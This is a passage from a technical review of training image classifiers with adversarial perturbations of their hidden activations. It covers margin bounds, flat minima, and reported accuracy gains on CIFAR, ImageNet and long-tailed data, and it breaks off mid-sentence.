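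Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) studied the corresponding problem for inputs in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They assumed that real images lie on a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. An on-manifold perturbation moves along the surface to another realistic image, and an off-manifold perturbation leaves it. To know the manifold exactly, they generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts with random shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Ordinary adversarial perturbations left this manifold almost at right angles, meaning that the realistic image nearest to the perturbed one was nearly always the original.

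Stutz and colleagues then made the adversary perturb the generator's settings, such as rotation and scale, so that every perturbed example was a realistic letter. In experiments with 250 to 40,000 training images, training on these examples improved test accuracy, most of all when there were few images. Training on ordinary, mostly off-manifold perturbations lowered test accuracy, and needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match normal training. They explain that the network then has to learn the adversary's noise patterns as well as the task.

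The benefit depended on how well they knew the manifold, which for real images they had to approximate with a learned generative model. The gain was still clear on handwritten letters and digits but shrank on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Adversarially chosen shifts, shears, scalings and rotations restored the gain on both datasets, and worked better than random transformations of the same kinds. That comparison supports choosing transformations adversarially, though only among those already known to preserve the label.

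Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021), in *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, attribute such failures to inexact encoding. When a generative model encodes an image and then decodes it, the result usually differs somewhat from the original. They use normalising flows, which are generative models with an exact inverse, so encoding loses nothing and every perturbed code decodes to an image. Success with perturbed generator codes shows that adversarial training on realistic variation can help when data is scarce. It does not show that perturbing a classifier's own activations produces such variation, because an ordinary classifier has no decoder.

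A realistic perturbation can also change the true label, as when a handwritten 5 turns into a 6. Stutz and colleagues count an on-manifold example as adversarial only if the network misclassifies it while its original label remains the most probable one. To preserve labels, they fitted a separate generative model to each class. Methods that perturb hidden activations usually keep the original label and rely on the perturbation being too small to change the true one.

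If we add a second training example, with activation (1, 2) and label −1, to the running example, the two activations are 1.414 apart. With a budget above 0.707, the regions around them overlap, and the adversary can move both examples to the same point, where the network cannot classify both correctly. If g is fixed and the upper part is a single linear unit without a bias, the best response is to set w to zero, which gives each label a probability of one half.

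Scarce data makes this danger harder to notice. In a sample of 20 examples, the nearest activation from another class may be far away, while a sample of 20,000 would contain much closer ones. A perturbation budget that looks safe on the small sample can therefore include activations whose true label is different.

### The all-layer margin

The strongest theoretical case for hidden perturbation comes from Wei and Ma's all-layer margin. Consider a network with k layers, f₁ to f_k, and give each layer its own perturbation:

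$$h_1=f_1(x)+\delta_1\lVert x\rVert,\qquad h_i=f_i(h_{i-1})+\delta_i\lVert h_{i-1}\rVert$$

Each perturbation scales with the length of that layer's input. For an example x with label y, the all-layer margin is then

$$m(x,y)=\min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_k}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}\quad\text{such that the output is not } y$$

The margin is zero if the network already misclassifies the example. Wei and Ma prove that, with probability at least 1 − τ over the random choice of n training examples, every network in the chosen family that classifies all of them correctly satisfies

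$$\text{test error}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{m(x_j,y_j)^2}}\;\log^2 n\;+\;\zeta$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- The test error is the probability that the network misclassifies a new example from the same source as the training data.
- The sign ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor".
- Cᵢ is the complexity of layer i, meaning how varied the functions are that the layer could compute. Covering all of them to within accuracy r takes a list of functions whose length has a logarithm of at most Cᵢ²/r². For ordinary layers, Cᵢ grows with the size of the weights.
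- The second square root is the root mean square of 1/m over the training set.
- ζ is a smaller term of order (log(1/τ) + log n)/n.

The complexities add across layers because the adversary can perturb every layer. If each layer's function changes slightly, the adversary can imitate or cancel the change by adding a suitable vector after that layer. The margin can therefore change by no more than the combined size of these changes. The ordinary output margin (the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score) lacks this property, and bounds based on it can grow exponentially with depth. The argument requires perturbations at all layers, so the theorem does not cover methods that perturb only one.

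With the complexities fixed, doubling every margin divides each 1/m² by four and halves the leading term. Quadrupling n also halves it, apart from the factor log² n, so a network with twice the margins needs about a quarter of the examples to reach the same leading term. In Wei and Ma's bounds that shrink faster with n, halving the measured quantities that replace 1/m likewise has the same effect as quadrupling n, again apart from logarithms.

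Because of the logarithm, increasing a small training set from 500 to 2,000 examples with the same margins reduces the leading term by only about 25%, instead of the 50% that 1/√n alone would give. Below about 55 examples, log² n/√n rises with n, so in this form the bound is not meaningful for training sets that small.

The smallest margins dominate the root mean square of 1/m, where m is an example's margin. If 99 training examples have a margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.05, it is 2.2, compared with 1 without the outlier. With only nine examples of margin 1 and the same outlier, it is 6.4. This favours an adversary that searches for each example's weak point over noise that mostly misses it.

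The bound does not prove that adversarial training reduces the data needed. It is an upper limit on the error, so a network with a lower limit can still have a higher error. It applies only to networks that make no training errors, and adversarial training with a large budget may leave some. Training also changes the layers' complexities. For a single linear layer with score w·x, the margin of a correctly classified example is |w·x|/‖x‖. Doubling w doubles the margin without changing any prediction, but it also doubles the layer's complexity, so the two effects cancel in the bound.

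The AMO algorithm takes a gradient step on a smooth substitute for the margin instead of computing the margin itself, and it scales each perturbation by the layer's output instead of its input. So even if AMO improves accuracy, the theorem may not explain why.

### Weight perturbations and flat minima

Another explanation for better generalisation concerns changes to the weights. A minimum of the training loss is flat if moderate changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, seeks such minima by training against the worst weight perturbation v of length at most ρ:

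$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} L(\theta+v,\,x_j,\,y_j)$$

Hidden perturbations are related to weight perturbations by an identity that Petzka and colleagues use. If W is the weight matrix that multiplies h, then for any square matrix A

$$W(h+Ah)=(W+WA)\,h.$$

Adding Ah to every activation vector h, with the same matrix A each time, has the same effect as adding WA to the weights W that multiply h. But adversarial training adds a separate vector to each example's hidden activations, and reproducing these perturbations generally requires different matrices for different examples.

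Feng, Zhang and Tu (2022), in *Activity-weight duality in feed forward neural networks reveals two co-determinants for generalization*, give a formula for the smallest weight change that imitates a given activation change. For a single linear unit it is

$$\Delta w=\frac{w\cdot\delta}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h.$$

In the running example, δ = (−0.354, 0.354) lowers the first example's score from 1 to 0.293, and so does the matching weight change, (−0.283, −0.141). But the weight change also helps the second example, which has activation (1, 2) and label −1, by moving its score from −1 to −1.57 and lowering its loss from 0.313 to 0.190.

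One weight change, (−0.707, 0.707), reproduces the worst hidden perturbation of both examples, but it is about three times as long as the change required for either example alone. A shared change exists whenever the activations of the training examples are linearly independent. They can be independent only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples. On a very small training set, the equivalence can therefore hold for all examples at once, though not with weight changes of the same size as for a single example.

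Li argues that training on hidden perturbations leads to flat minima because each perturbation is equivalent to a change in the weights that produce h. But Li shows this equivalence only approximately and "for the given input", so it does not follow that training leads to flat minima of the average loss. The equivalence can fail even for one input. A rectified linear unit never outputs a negative number, so no change to its incoming weights can reproduce a perturbation that makes its activation negative.

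Robustness to weight perturbations does not guarantee robustness to activation perturbations either. *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that perturbing the weights changes hidden activations in correlated ways, so it cannot reproduce the uncorrelated changes an adversary can make. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021), SAM's adversary is also weaker than one that could perturb the weights separately for each example, because SAM uses one perturbation per batch.

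Opazo gives a minimal case in which the average loss is flat at its minimum while the loss of each example still has a steep slope. Three training examples have the same activation, but two belong to one class and one to the other. Their nonzero gradients cancel at the minimum of the average loss. For one small shift of an activation, an estimate based on curvature alone was more than 210 times too low.

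Flatness is also an unreliable guide to generalisation. *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay* (2026) cites evidence that the sharpness of the final solution does not consistently predict accuracy on new data, and that SAM can help for other reasons. Petzka and colleagues prove a link between flatness and generalisation, but their proof assumes that labels stay constant around each training activation and that the sample represents the data well. They tested the first condition by varying the separation between classes, using 100 synthetic datasets of 500 examples at each degree of separation. Flatness correlated with the generalisation gap when the classes were well separated, but not when labels changed within small neighbourhoods.

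Their theorem also averages over random directions instead of taking the worst one, so it supports random hidden noise at least as much as adversarial perturbation.

### What to expect when data is scarce

The all-layer bound suggests that larger margins help most with small training sets. Ignoring logarithms, its leading term is ten times larger with 500 examples than with 50,000, so halving that term lowers the bound by ten times as much. Feng and colleagues' analysis leads to a similar conclusion. They compare each test example with the nearest training example of the same class, and the gap in loss depends on the distance between the two activations relative to the activations' length. That distance grows with fewer training examples, so hidden perturbations have more variation to cover.

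Petzka and colleagues split the generalisation gap into two parts. The first is how the loss changes in neighbourhoods around the training activations, and the second is how badly those neighbourhoods represent the real distribution. Hidden perturbation can directly reduce the first part but cannot fix the second. The second is likely to dominate when a class has only a few examples, because small neighbourhoods around those examples don't include varieties of the class that the sample missed. Their worst-case bound on the gap shrinks as n^(−2/(4+d)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of hidden features. With 10 features, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data, and with hundreds of features the bound is useless in practice.

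Flatness at the training points may not extend to new points either. In experiments on inputs, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a large difference between gradient sizes on training and test images. They suggest that, away from the training set, networks may return to the steep slopes they had before training. This could be a bigger problem with a small training set, which leaves more of the space uncovered.

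A budget that is too small soon has almost no effect. Once a network assigns 99% probability to a training example's correct label, a budget of 0.5 in the running example adds only about 0.01 to the loss. A large network can reach that confidence quickly on a few hundred images.

If the budget is too large, the network underfits and cannot learn even the training set. The linear unit that had to set w to zero is the extreme case. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) observed a milder version with weight perturbations, which they call internal perturbations. As they increased the random weight noise during training, the clean accuracy of a CIFAR-100 network fell from 79.3% to 77.1%. Strong SAM perturbations made the gradients vanish and training converge poorly, and they reduced this problem by raising the strength gradually. Hidden perturbations may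 need a similar schedule because the activations of different classes lie close together early in training.

The four kinds of scarcity should therefore give different results. In few-shot recognition and fine-tuning, g has already learned from abundant data which variation to compress, so the long axes of the ellipse are more likely to be irrelevant variation. The benefit should grow as labelled examples become fewer, provided the new task depends on the same features. A network trained from scratch on a few hundred images has not had this earlier training, so the benefit of perturbation when training from scratch could peak at a moderate training-set size and disappear with smaller sets.

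When some classes have many more examples than others, g can learn from the common classes which variation to compress, but the rare classes still lack examples. Work on weight perturbation gives indirect evidence that regularisation can help the rare classes. In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) found that networks trained with extra weight on rare classes tended to stop at saddle points for those classes, where the loss still falls in some directions. SAM, which perturbs the weights, significantly improved accuracy on those classes. Adversarial perturbation of hidden activations might not have the same effect. A single perturbation budget for all classes could also easily be too large for the rare ones, because their few activations give little indication of where the neighbouring classes begin.

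## Results on full-size image datasets

Adversarial hidden perturbations improved clean accuracy in most reported experiments on full-size image datasets, usually by one to three percentage points. The gains were smaller where ordinary training already worked well. None of the main experiments compared the perturbations with random noise tuned to its own best strength. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, CIFAR-10 has 5,000, CIFAR-100 has 500, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has about 1,200.

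### The early disagreement on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues got their favourable MNIST result with a network that had two hidden layers of 100 units each. For each layer they kept a separate pool of adversarial examples, continually replaced some of the examples with new ones, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data. They used each altered activation to train only the layers above it.

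On MNIST, adversarial training gave just under 1.2% error, against about 1.3% for dropout. The test set has 10,000 digits, so the difference is roughly ten digits, which could be due to chance. The lead over weight decay, about 40 digits, is more convincing. Szegedy and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and planned a systematic comparison of layers.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who usually did better by perturbing the input, gave no error rates for their hidden-layer runs.

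The scale problem may explain part of the conflict. The activations of Goodfellow and colleagues' unbounded units could grow until the perturbation budget was too small to matter, whereas sigmoid activations are bounded. At most, this explains why hidden perturbation failed with unbounded units. In a model with saturating units, Goodfellow and colleagues found that hidden and input perturbations worked about equally well, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had found hidden perturbations better.

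The two adversaries also differed. FGSM takes a step of fixed size, while Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that alters the prediction. If they did the same at the hidden layers, rescaling the activations would not have weakened their adversary, because the smallest such change grows in proportion to the activations. Neither group tested which difference mattered.

Goodfellow and colleagues also disagreed with Szegedy and colleagues about which hidden layer to perturb. They found that perturbing the final hidden layer made the network underfit, and their best results from perturbing hidden layers never involved that one. They argue that the only parts of the network above it, a linear layer and a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities), are too simple to learn to resist the perturbation. But Szegedy and colleagues seemed to gain most from perturbing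 the higher hidden layer, which is the final one in a network with two hidden layers.

Perturbing the input alone can also work very well on MNIST. In *Improving Back-Propagation by Adding an Adversarial Gradient*, Nøkland trained only on FGSM-altered digits and reached 0.95% error with sigmoid units and 0.78% with rectified linear units, against published figures of 1.60% and 1.40% for ordinary training. These networks had up to 1,200 units per layer, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would compare with hidden perturbation in a network of 100 units.

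On CIFAR-10, the effect of input perturbation depended on how Nøkland prepared the images. After whitening, which removes correlations between pixels, input perturbation cut a convolutional network's error from 14.50% to 13.62%, though dropout did better with 12.97%. After simple standardisation, input perturbation raised the error from 15.65% to 17.09%. If a method that perturbs hidden activations beats input perturbation in one set-up, this may therefore be because input perturbation works badly in that set-up.

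### Three methods for deep networks

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues applied hidden perturbation to much deeper networks, using gradients from the previous batch. On VGG, a plain convolutional network, average accuracy over five runs rose from 92.1% to 92.65% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.8% to 72.3% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the accuracy of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, rose from 56.1% to 59.2%. The ordinary residual networks overfitted when trained too long, so the researchers stopped those runs early. The perturbed networks did not need early stopping, which is consistent with the perturbation acting as a regulariser.

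The method also improved on dropout. On CIFAR-100, VGG scored 70.5% with dropout, 72.3% with hidden perturbation and 73.1% with both. A wide residual network had 17.1% error on the same dataset with the method, against 18.85% with dropout. However, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took the dropout figure from an earlier publication instead of training the network with dropout themselves.

You, Ye and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Noise Layer*, went back to each example's own gradient. At every chosen layer their perturbation is

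$$\delta = r\, s(h)\,\frac{\nabla_h L}{\lVert\nabla_h L\rVert_\infty},$$

where s(h) is the standard deviation of the layer's activations, the denominator is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, and r is a random strength between 0 and ε. The factor s(h) makes the perturbation grow with the activations. It mattered: on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 had 7.47% error with ordinary training, 6.53% with the perturbation but without s(h), and 5.91% with both. About 40% of the improvement therefore came from fixing the scale.

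Their method nearly doubled training time, so they also made a faster version that stores a recent gradient for each class and reuses it for later examples of that class. It added about 11% to the time per epoch and did almost as well. On ImageNet, it raised AlexNet's accuracy from 56.35% to 60.52%.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition*, perturbed activations in the last block of residual networks at three strengths. Their method, A-FAN, then standardises each clean activation and gives it the mean and standard deviation of the perturbed one:

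$$h_{\text{mix}}=\sigma_{\text{adv}}\,\frac{h-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}+\mu_{\text{adv}}$$

The network trains on both h and the mixed versions. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation alone raised the accuracy of a 56-layer residual network from 93.59% to 94.45%, and adding the exchange of statistics raised it to 94.82%. On ImageNet, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points on five networks.

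All three groups tested residual networks with 20 and 56 layers, so their accuracies can be compared. Each cell lists accuracy with ordinary training first, then with hidden-activation perturbation.

| Network and dataset | Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | You and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% → 91.1% | 90.3% → 92.9% | 91.3% → 92.5% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 91.5% → 94.1% | 91.6% → 94.7% | 93.6% → 94.8% |
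| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 64.0% → 66.9% | 63.7% → 69.5% | 66.9% → 67.9% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 68.2% → 71.4% | 68.1% → 72.7% | 71.2% → 72.4% |

The ordinary networks of Chen and colleagues beat those of the other two groups by one to three points, although they trained on only 90% of the images. They also roughly matched the *perturbed* networks of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. Better ordinary training could therefore account for most of the apparent gain from perturbation in the 2017 experiments. The perturbed networks of You and colleagues, however, still beat the best ordinary ones by 1.1 to 2.6 points. The comparison is rough because the three groups used different code and possibly different data augmentation, but a gain of about one point is the safer estimate for a well-trained network.

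You and colleagues also tested eight other network designs and improved all of them on both CIFAR datasets. For example, a ResNet-18's error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.98% to 4.21%, compared with 5.03% using dropout. The training schedules differed, however. The ordinary networks trained for 200 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate. The perturbed ones trained for 100 epochs, then another 100 without the perturbation at the lowest learning rate. For at least two designs, You and colleagues also compared values of ε by test error, which favours the perturbation method because only it has an ε to choose.

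### Which layer, and how strong a perturbation

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested the effect of depth by perturbing progressively more layers of VGG, starting from the first. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, ordinary training gave 89.4% accuracy. Perturbing everything up to the first pooling layer gave 89.5%, up to the third 90.24%, up to the fourth 91.1% and up to the fifth 91.3%. Most of the gain came when deeper layers were added, but each step also increased the number of perturbed layers, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of depth from the effect of perturbing more layers.

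Chen and colleagues perturbed one block at a time in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and got the best accuracy from the last block. Perturbing several blocks at once made accuracy worse. Li, who computes one perturbation per class, also got the best results with a late layer. These results favour Szegedy and colleagues over Goodfellow and colleagues on how deep to perturb. The small perturbation budgets may explain this, since a simple upper part of the network can resist a weak perturbation without underfitting.

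The useful range of perturbation strengths can be narrow. With one PGD step on ImageNet, Chen and colleagues raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.38% to 70.25%, but three steps lowered it to 68.65% and five to 67.42%. Each step changed an entry by at most 0.5/255, far less than their usual budget of 8/255, so extra steps probably made the perturbation larger as well as bringing it closer to the worst case. Evidently, a perturbation closer to the worst case does not always regularise better. This fits poorly with explanations that rely on the worst case, such as the all-layer margin.

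### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues made the most direct comparison of input and hidden perturbation in one experiment on CIFAR-10, without data augmentation or dropout. They trained the same kind of network in five ways, then attacked the test images with FGSM at several strengths ε.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
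| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 49.6% | 34.7% |
| Input FGSM, with clean loss | 88.7% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| Hidden FGSM, with clean loss | 90.9% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 69.9% |
| Hidden, borrowed gradients | 91.2% | 88.0% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Hidden, borrowed gradients, with clean loss | 91.5% | 86.1% | 81.4% | 64.8% |

Hidden FGSM scored 2.2 points higher than input FGSM on clean images but 7.2 points lower under the strongest attack. The weakest attack was an exception, since two of the hidden methods also scored slightly higher there.

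To find out why, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 39.5% with ordinary training, 40.5% with input FGSM and 43.3% with hidden perturbation. They also computed the singular values of J, the matrix of derivatives of the network's lower part. Each singular value measures how strongly the lower part responds to changes in one direction. Input FGSM greatly reduced the response in every direction, whereas hidden perturbation greatly reduced it only in directions where it was already weaker. They infer that the network trained with hidden perturbation keeps the variation that distinguishes the classes and discards the rest.

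This agrees with the geometry of the ellipse, in which a hidden budget covers the largest input changes in the directions that g compresses. It may also explain why robust accuracy suffers, since an attacker can still use the directions to which the network responds strongly. The evidence comes from one small network with low accuracy, so the explanation may not apply to deep networks.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks trained on adversarially perturbed inputs with ordinary networks, almost all of them matched to the same or a related architecture. With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. Where the architectures matched exactly, the losses were 7.9 and 14.0 points. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 would be expected if training with input perturbations needs more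 images per class, as Stutz and colleagues found with their synthetic letters, but CIFAR-100 is also the harder dataset.

Hidden perturbation avoids this drawback, but it gives little protection against a strong attack. FGSM takes only one step, so the robust accuracies in the table are probably too high. Chen and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. Accuracy was 0.00% after ordinary training, 4.86% after A-FAN and 50.72% after input-space adversarial training.

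You et al. seem to avoid the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Their VGG-16 scored 93.9% on clean images and 61.0% under their strongest FGSM attack, compared with 91.9% and 53.9% for input-space adversarial training. However, in this experiment they perturbed the input as well as the hidden layers, and they tested only with FGSM.

Researchers who want robust accuracy tend to combine training against input perturbations with training against hidden-layer perturbations. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) showed that networks trained only against input perturbations were still highly vulnerable to perturbations of their hidden layers, and that further training against these raised robust accuracy. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) used hidden-layer perturbations to make fast, single-step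 adversarial training more reliable.

Perturbing the input can also raise clean accuracy. AdvProp trains on altered images but normalises them separately from clean ones. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of an efficient ImageNet network from 77.0% to 77.6%, while A-FAN reached 77.5% in less than half the training time. On CIFAR-10, AdvProp raised accuracy by 0.22 points and A-FAN by 0.37. The main advantage of hidden perturbation over input perturbation with separate normalisation was therefore its shorter training time.

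### Adversarial direction or any disturbance

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues added random noise to the hidden activations of an already trained network, but did not train a network with such noise as a control. Their results still raise doubts about how much the exact adversarial direction matters. With the clean loss included in both cases, training with gradients from other images gave 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.9% for each image's own gradients.

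A measurement by You and colleagues makes this result more surprising. In a small MNIST network, they computed the cosine similarity between gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.77 between images of the same class and −0.13 to 0.09 between images of different classes. If the same holds on CIFAR-10, where nine in ten borrowed gradients come from another class, a borrowed perturbation is usually almost perpendicular to the worst direction for the image that receives it. Unlike most random noise, it may still lie along a direction to which the network is sensitive. The benefit could therefore come from perturbing along sensitive directions in general, even if they are not the worst ones for each example.

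You et al. also trained with random noise, adding Gaussian noise to the hidden layers in six combinations of network and dataset. The error rose slightly every time. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, it rose from 31.9% to 32.6%, while adversarial noise reduced it to 27.3%. This is the best evidence from full-size datasets that adversarial noise helps more than random noise.

The comparison with random noise is still weaker than it looks, because they report only one noise strength, with a standard deviation of 0.0075 in their smallest network. Random noise can have little effect on a network. On Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' trained VGG, noise at a nominal intensity of 0.04 left accuracy at 91.9%, while borrowed gradients cut it to 48.2%.

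Chen and colleagues ran a similar control on object detection, the task of drawing boxes around objects and naming them. On Pascal VOC 2007, a fairly small set of photographs, A-FAN raised the detection score from 73.96% to 75.38%, while Gaussian noise with the same nominal strength gave 73.91%. That strength was only 0.3/255, or about 0.001, so the noise's lack of effect is not surprising.

You et al. also reversed the sign of their perturbation, so that it lowered the loss. ResNet-56's error on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.45% to 75.80%. VGG-16 reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set within a few epochs but never exceeded 45.69% on the test set. They attribute this to narrower margins. Another explanation is that the perturbation depends on the correct label, so the upper part of the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation, which is absent at test time. Under either explanation,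 the experiment shows that the sign matters, but not that adversarial perturbation works better than well-chosen noise.

Random noise can help if researchers choose its type and timing well. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) reports that injecting noise intermittently during training improves clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Convolutional networks benefited more from impulse noise, and attention-based networks from Gaussian noise. You et al. gave convolutional networks continuous Gaussian noise, so both the type and the timing may have been unfavourable.

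Theory doesn't clearly support their result either. *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) argues from information theory that Gaussian noise should regularise more strongly than other kinds of random noise, and that normally distributed activations can tolerate more of it. If so, Gaussian noise might have failed in an ordinary network because of how the activations were distributed or how strong the noise was.

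Independent replication is also scarce. You et al. list five results for the borrowed-gradient method in their table, but all five match the published figures exactly, so they evidently copied them instead of repeating the experiment. Li's 2026 experiments on the full CIFAR datasets include dropout and Manifold Mixup, but not additive random noise or an adversary that perturbs each example separately.

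### Do fewer images per class increase the gain?

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many per class. If scarcity increased the benefit, the gains should be larger on CIFAR-100. Whether they are larger for ResNet-56 depends on how one measures the gain.

| Experiment | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images per class | CIFAR-100, 500 images per class |
|---|---|---|
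| Sankaranarayanan and colleagues | 2.6 points, 30% of errors removed | 3.2 points, 10% of errors removed |
| You and colleagues | 3.1 points, 37% of errors removed | 4.6 points, 14% of errors removed |
| Chen and colleagues | 1.2 points, 19% of errors removed | 1.1 points, 4% of errors removed |

Two of the three groups gained more percentage points on CIFAR-100, but all three removed a larger share of their errors on CIFAR-10. The eight other designs that You and colleagues tested all gained more points on CIFAR-100 and removed a larger share of errors on CIFAR-10. Neither measure isolates the effect of scarcity, because CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and networks start with several times as many errors on it.

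AlexNet gained 3.1 and 4.2 points on ImageNet, so the effect is not confined to small datasets. ImageNet has 24 times as many images as CIFAR-10, though fewer per class. AlexNet also had plenty of room to improve, since the weakest ordinary ImageNet network in Chen and colleagues' tests was 13 points more accurate.

A cleaner test would keep the classes the same and vary only the number of images. Chen and colleagues came close to this when they checked their ImageNet results. They normally held back 10% of the training images for validation, and in that setting A-FAN raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.21% to 76.33%, a gain of 1.12 points. With all the images, accuracy rose from 75.98% to 76.63%, a gain of 0.65 points. A-FAN with 90% of the images therefore beat ordinary training with all of them. The larger gain with less data is what one would expect if scarcity increased the benefit,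 but a difference of half a point between single comparisons could easily be chance.

Chen and colleagues argue that small datasets benefit more, based mainly on their object detection results. With a ResNet-50 backbone (the network that extracts the features), the score rose by 1.42 points on Pascal VOC 2007 and by 0.81 on COCO, which has more than ten times as much data. With ResNet-101, the gains were 1.39 and 0.41. They saw the same pattern in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. With ResNet-50, they gained 1.0 to 1.3 points on the Pascal datasets and 0.4 on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes that they describe as much larger.

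In another of their detection experiments, they added the Pascal VOC 2012 images to the 2007 training set and changed the training recipe. A-FAN's gain with ResNet-101 rose from 1.39 to 3.66 points, even though there was more data. This increase is more than twice the difference in gain between Pascal VOC 2007 and COCO, so the training recipe may affect the gain at least as much as dataset size does.

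## Results with small or uneven training sets

The gain from hidden perturbation grows when training images are less varied, but there is little evidence about truly small training sets. The largest gains on small sets came from perturbing the latent code of a separate generative model instead of the classifier's activations. The experiments that perturbed the classifier's activations when labels were few also gave it many unlabelled inputs. The tests below are ordered from least to most like real data scarcity.

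### Less variety in the same number of images

Wei and Ma tested AMO, which perturbs all layers at once, on the full CIFAR datasets with and without data augmentation. Augmentation on CIFAR usually means random crops and mirror images. Without it, the network sees the same 50,000 images in every epoch, so the training data is less varied. Each cell gives the error with ordinary training, the error with AMO and the share of errors removed.

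| Dataset and wide residual network | With augmentation | Without augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 16 layers | 4.15% → 3.42% (18%) | 9.59% → 6.74% (30%) |
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | 3.82% → 3.00% (21%) | 8.28% → 6.47% (22%) |
| CIFAR-100, 16 layers | 20.12% → 19.14% (5%) | 31.94% → 26.09% (18%) |
| CIFAR-100, 28 layers | 18.85% → 17.78% (6%) | 30.04% → 24.67% (18%) |

AMO lowered the error by 1.8 to 5.9 points without augmentation, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 points with it. It also removed a larger share of the errors without augmentation, though only slightly larger for the deeper network on CIFAR-10. These two measures disagreed when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were used to test the effect of scarcity. Here they agree, and the classes and the network stay the same, so this is better evidence that a lack of variety increases the benefit.

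The benefits of AMO and augmentation seem to partly overlap. For the 16-layer network on CIFAR-10, augmentation alone cut the error by 5.44 points and AMO alone by 2.85. Across the four pairs, AMO alone achieved between 41% and 52% of the error reduction from augmentation, but it added little when combined with augmentation. Hidden perturbation is therefore less useful to practitioners who can specify suitable transformations of their data.

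AMO also reduced the error when a fifth of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, from 9.43% to 6.72% for the 16-layer network and from 8.17% to 6.01% for the 28-layer one. A network can fit random labels only by memorising them, so this suggests the perturbation makes memorising harder.

As a random control, Wei and Ma trained the same networks with dropout and tuned its rate. With augmentation, dropout gave error rates of 4.04% and 3.52% on CIFAR-10 and 19.57% and 18.77% on CIFAR-100. AMO's error was 0.4 to 1.0 points lower each time, even though its step size was the same in every experiment. They made this comparison only with augmentation, so there is no random control for AMO's largest gains, which came without it.

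Each figure is the lowest validation error from a single run. Reporting the best epoch hides overfitting later in training, so the figures may understate AMO's advantage. The lack of repeated runs matters little for a gain of five points, but it makes the 0.43-point lead over dropout on CIFAR-100 uncertain.

On full-size data, AMO lowered VGG-19's error on CIFAR-10 from 5.66% to 5.06% and, when combined with adversarial training on the inputs, lowered the 16-layer network's error under a strong PGD attack from 48.75% to 45.94%.

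### Rare classes

In many real datasets, a few classes have most of the images. Researchers imitate this with CIFAR-100-LT ("long-tailed"), a version of CIFAR-100 in which they cut each class to fewer images than the one before. At an imbalance of 100 to 1, the largest class can have 500 images and the smallest five.

Some standard remedies for uneven training sets perturb the network at its last step by changing the logits, the class scores it outputs before the softmax. *Class-Level Logit Perturbation* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2022) analyses these methods. One of them, logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training data to that class's score during training. If one class has five training images and another has 500, this lowers the rare class's score by log 100, or about 4.6, relative to the common class's. The network has to learn scores large enough to overcome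 that difference, and the adjustment is not applied at test time.

Li and colleagues conjecture that raising a class's training loss in this way improves accuracy on that class relative to others, and that lowering the loss does the reverse. ISDA, one of the methods they analysed, raises the loss of every class without favouring the rare ones, and it did worst on CIFAR-100-LT. An adversary with the same perturbation limit for all classes might do poorly there for the same reason.

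Li, a different researcher, moves this idea to a hidden layer. The method, called LPA, computes one perturbation δ_c for each class c and adds it to the hidden activation of every image in that class. Training minimises

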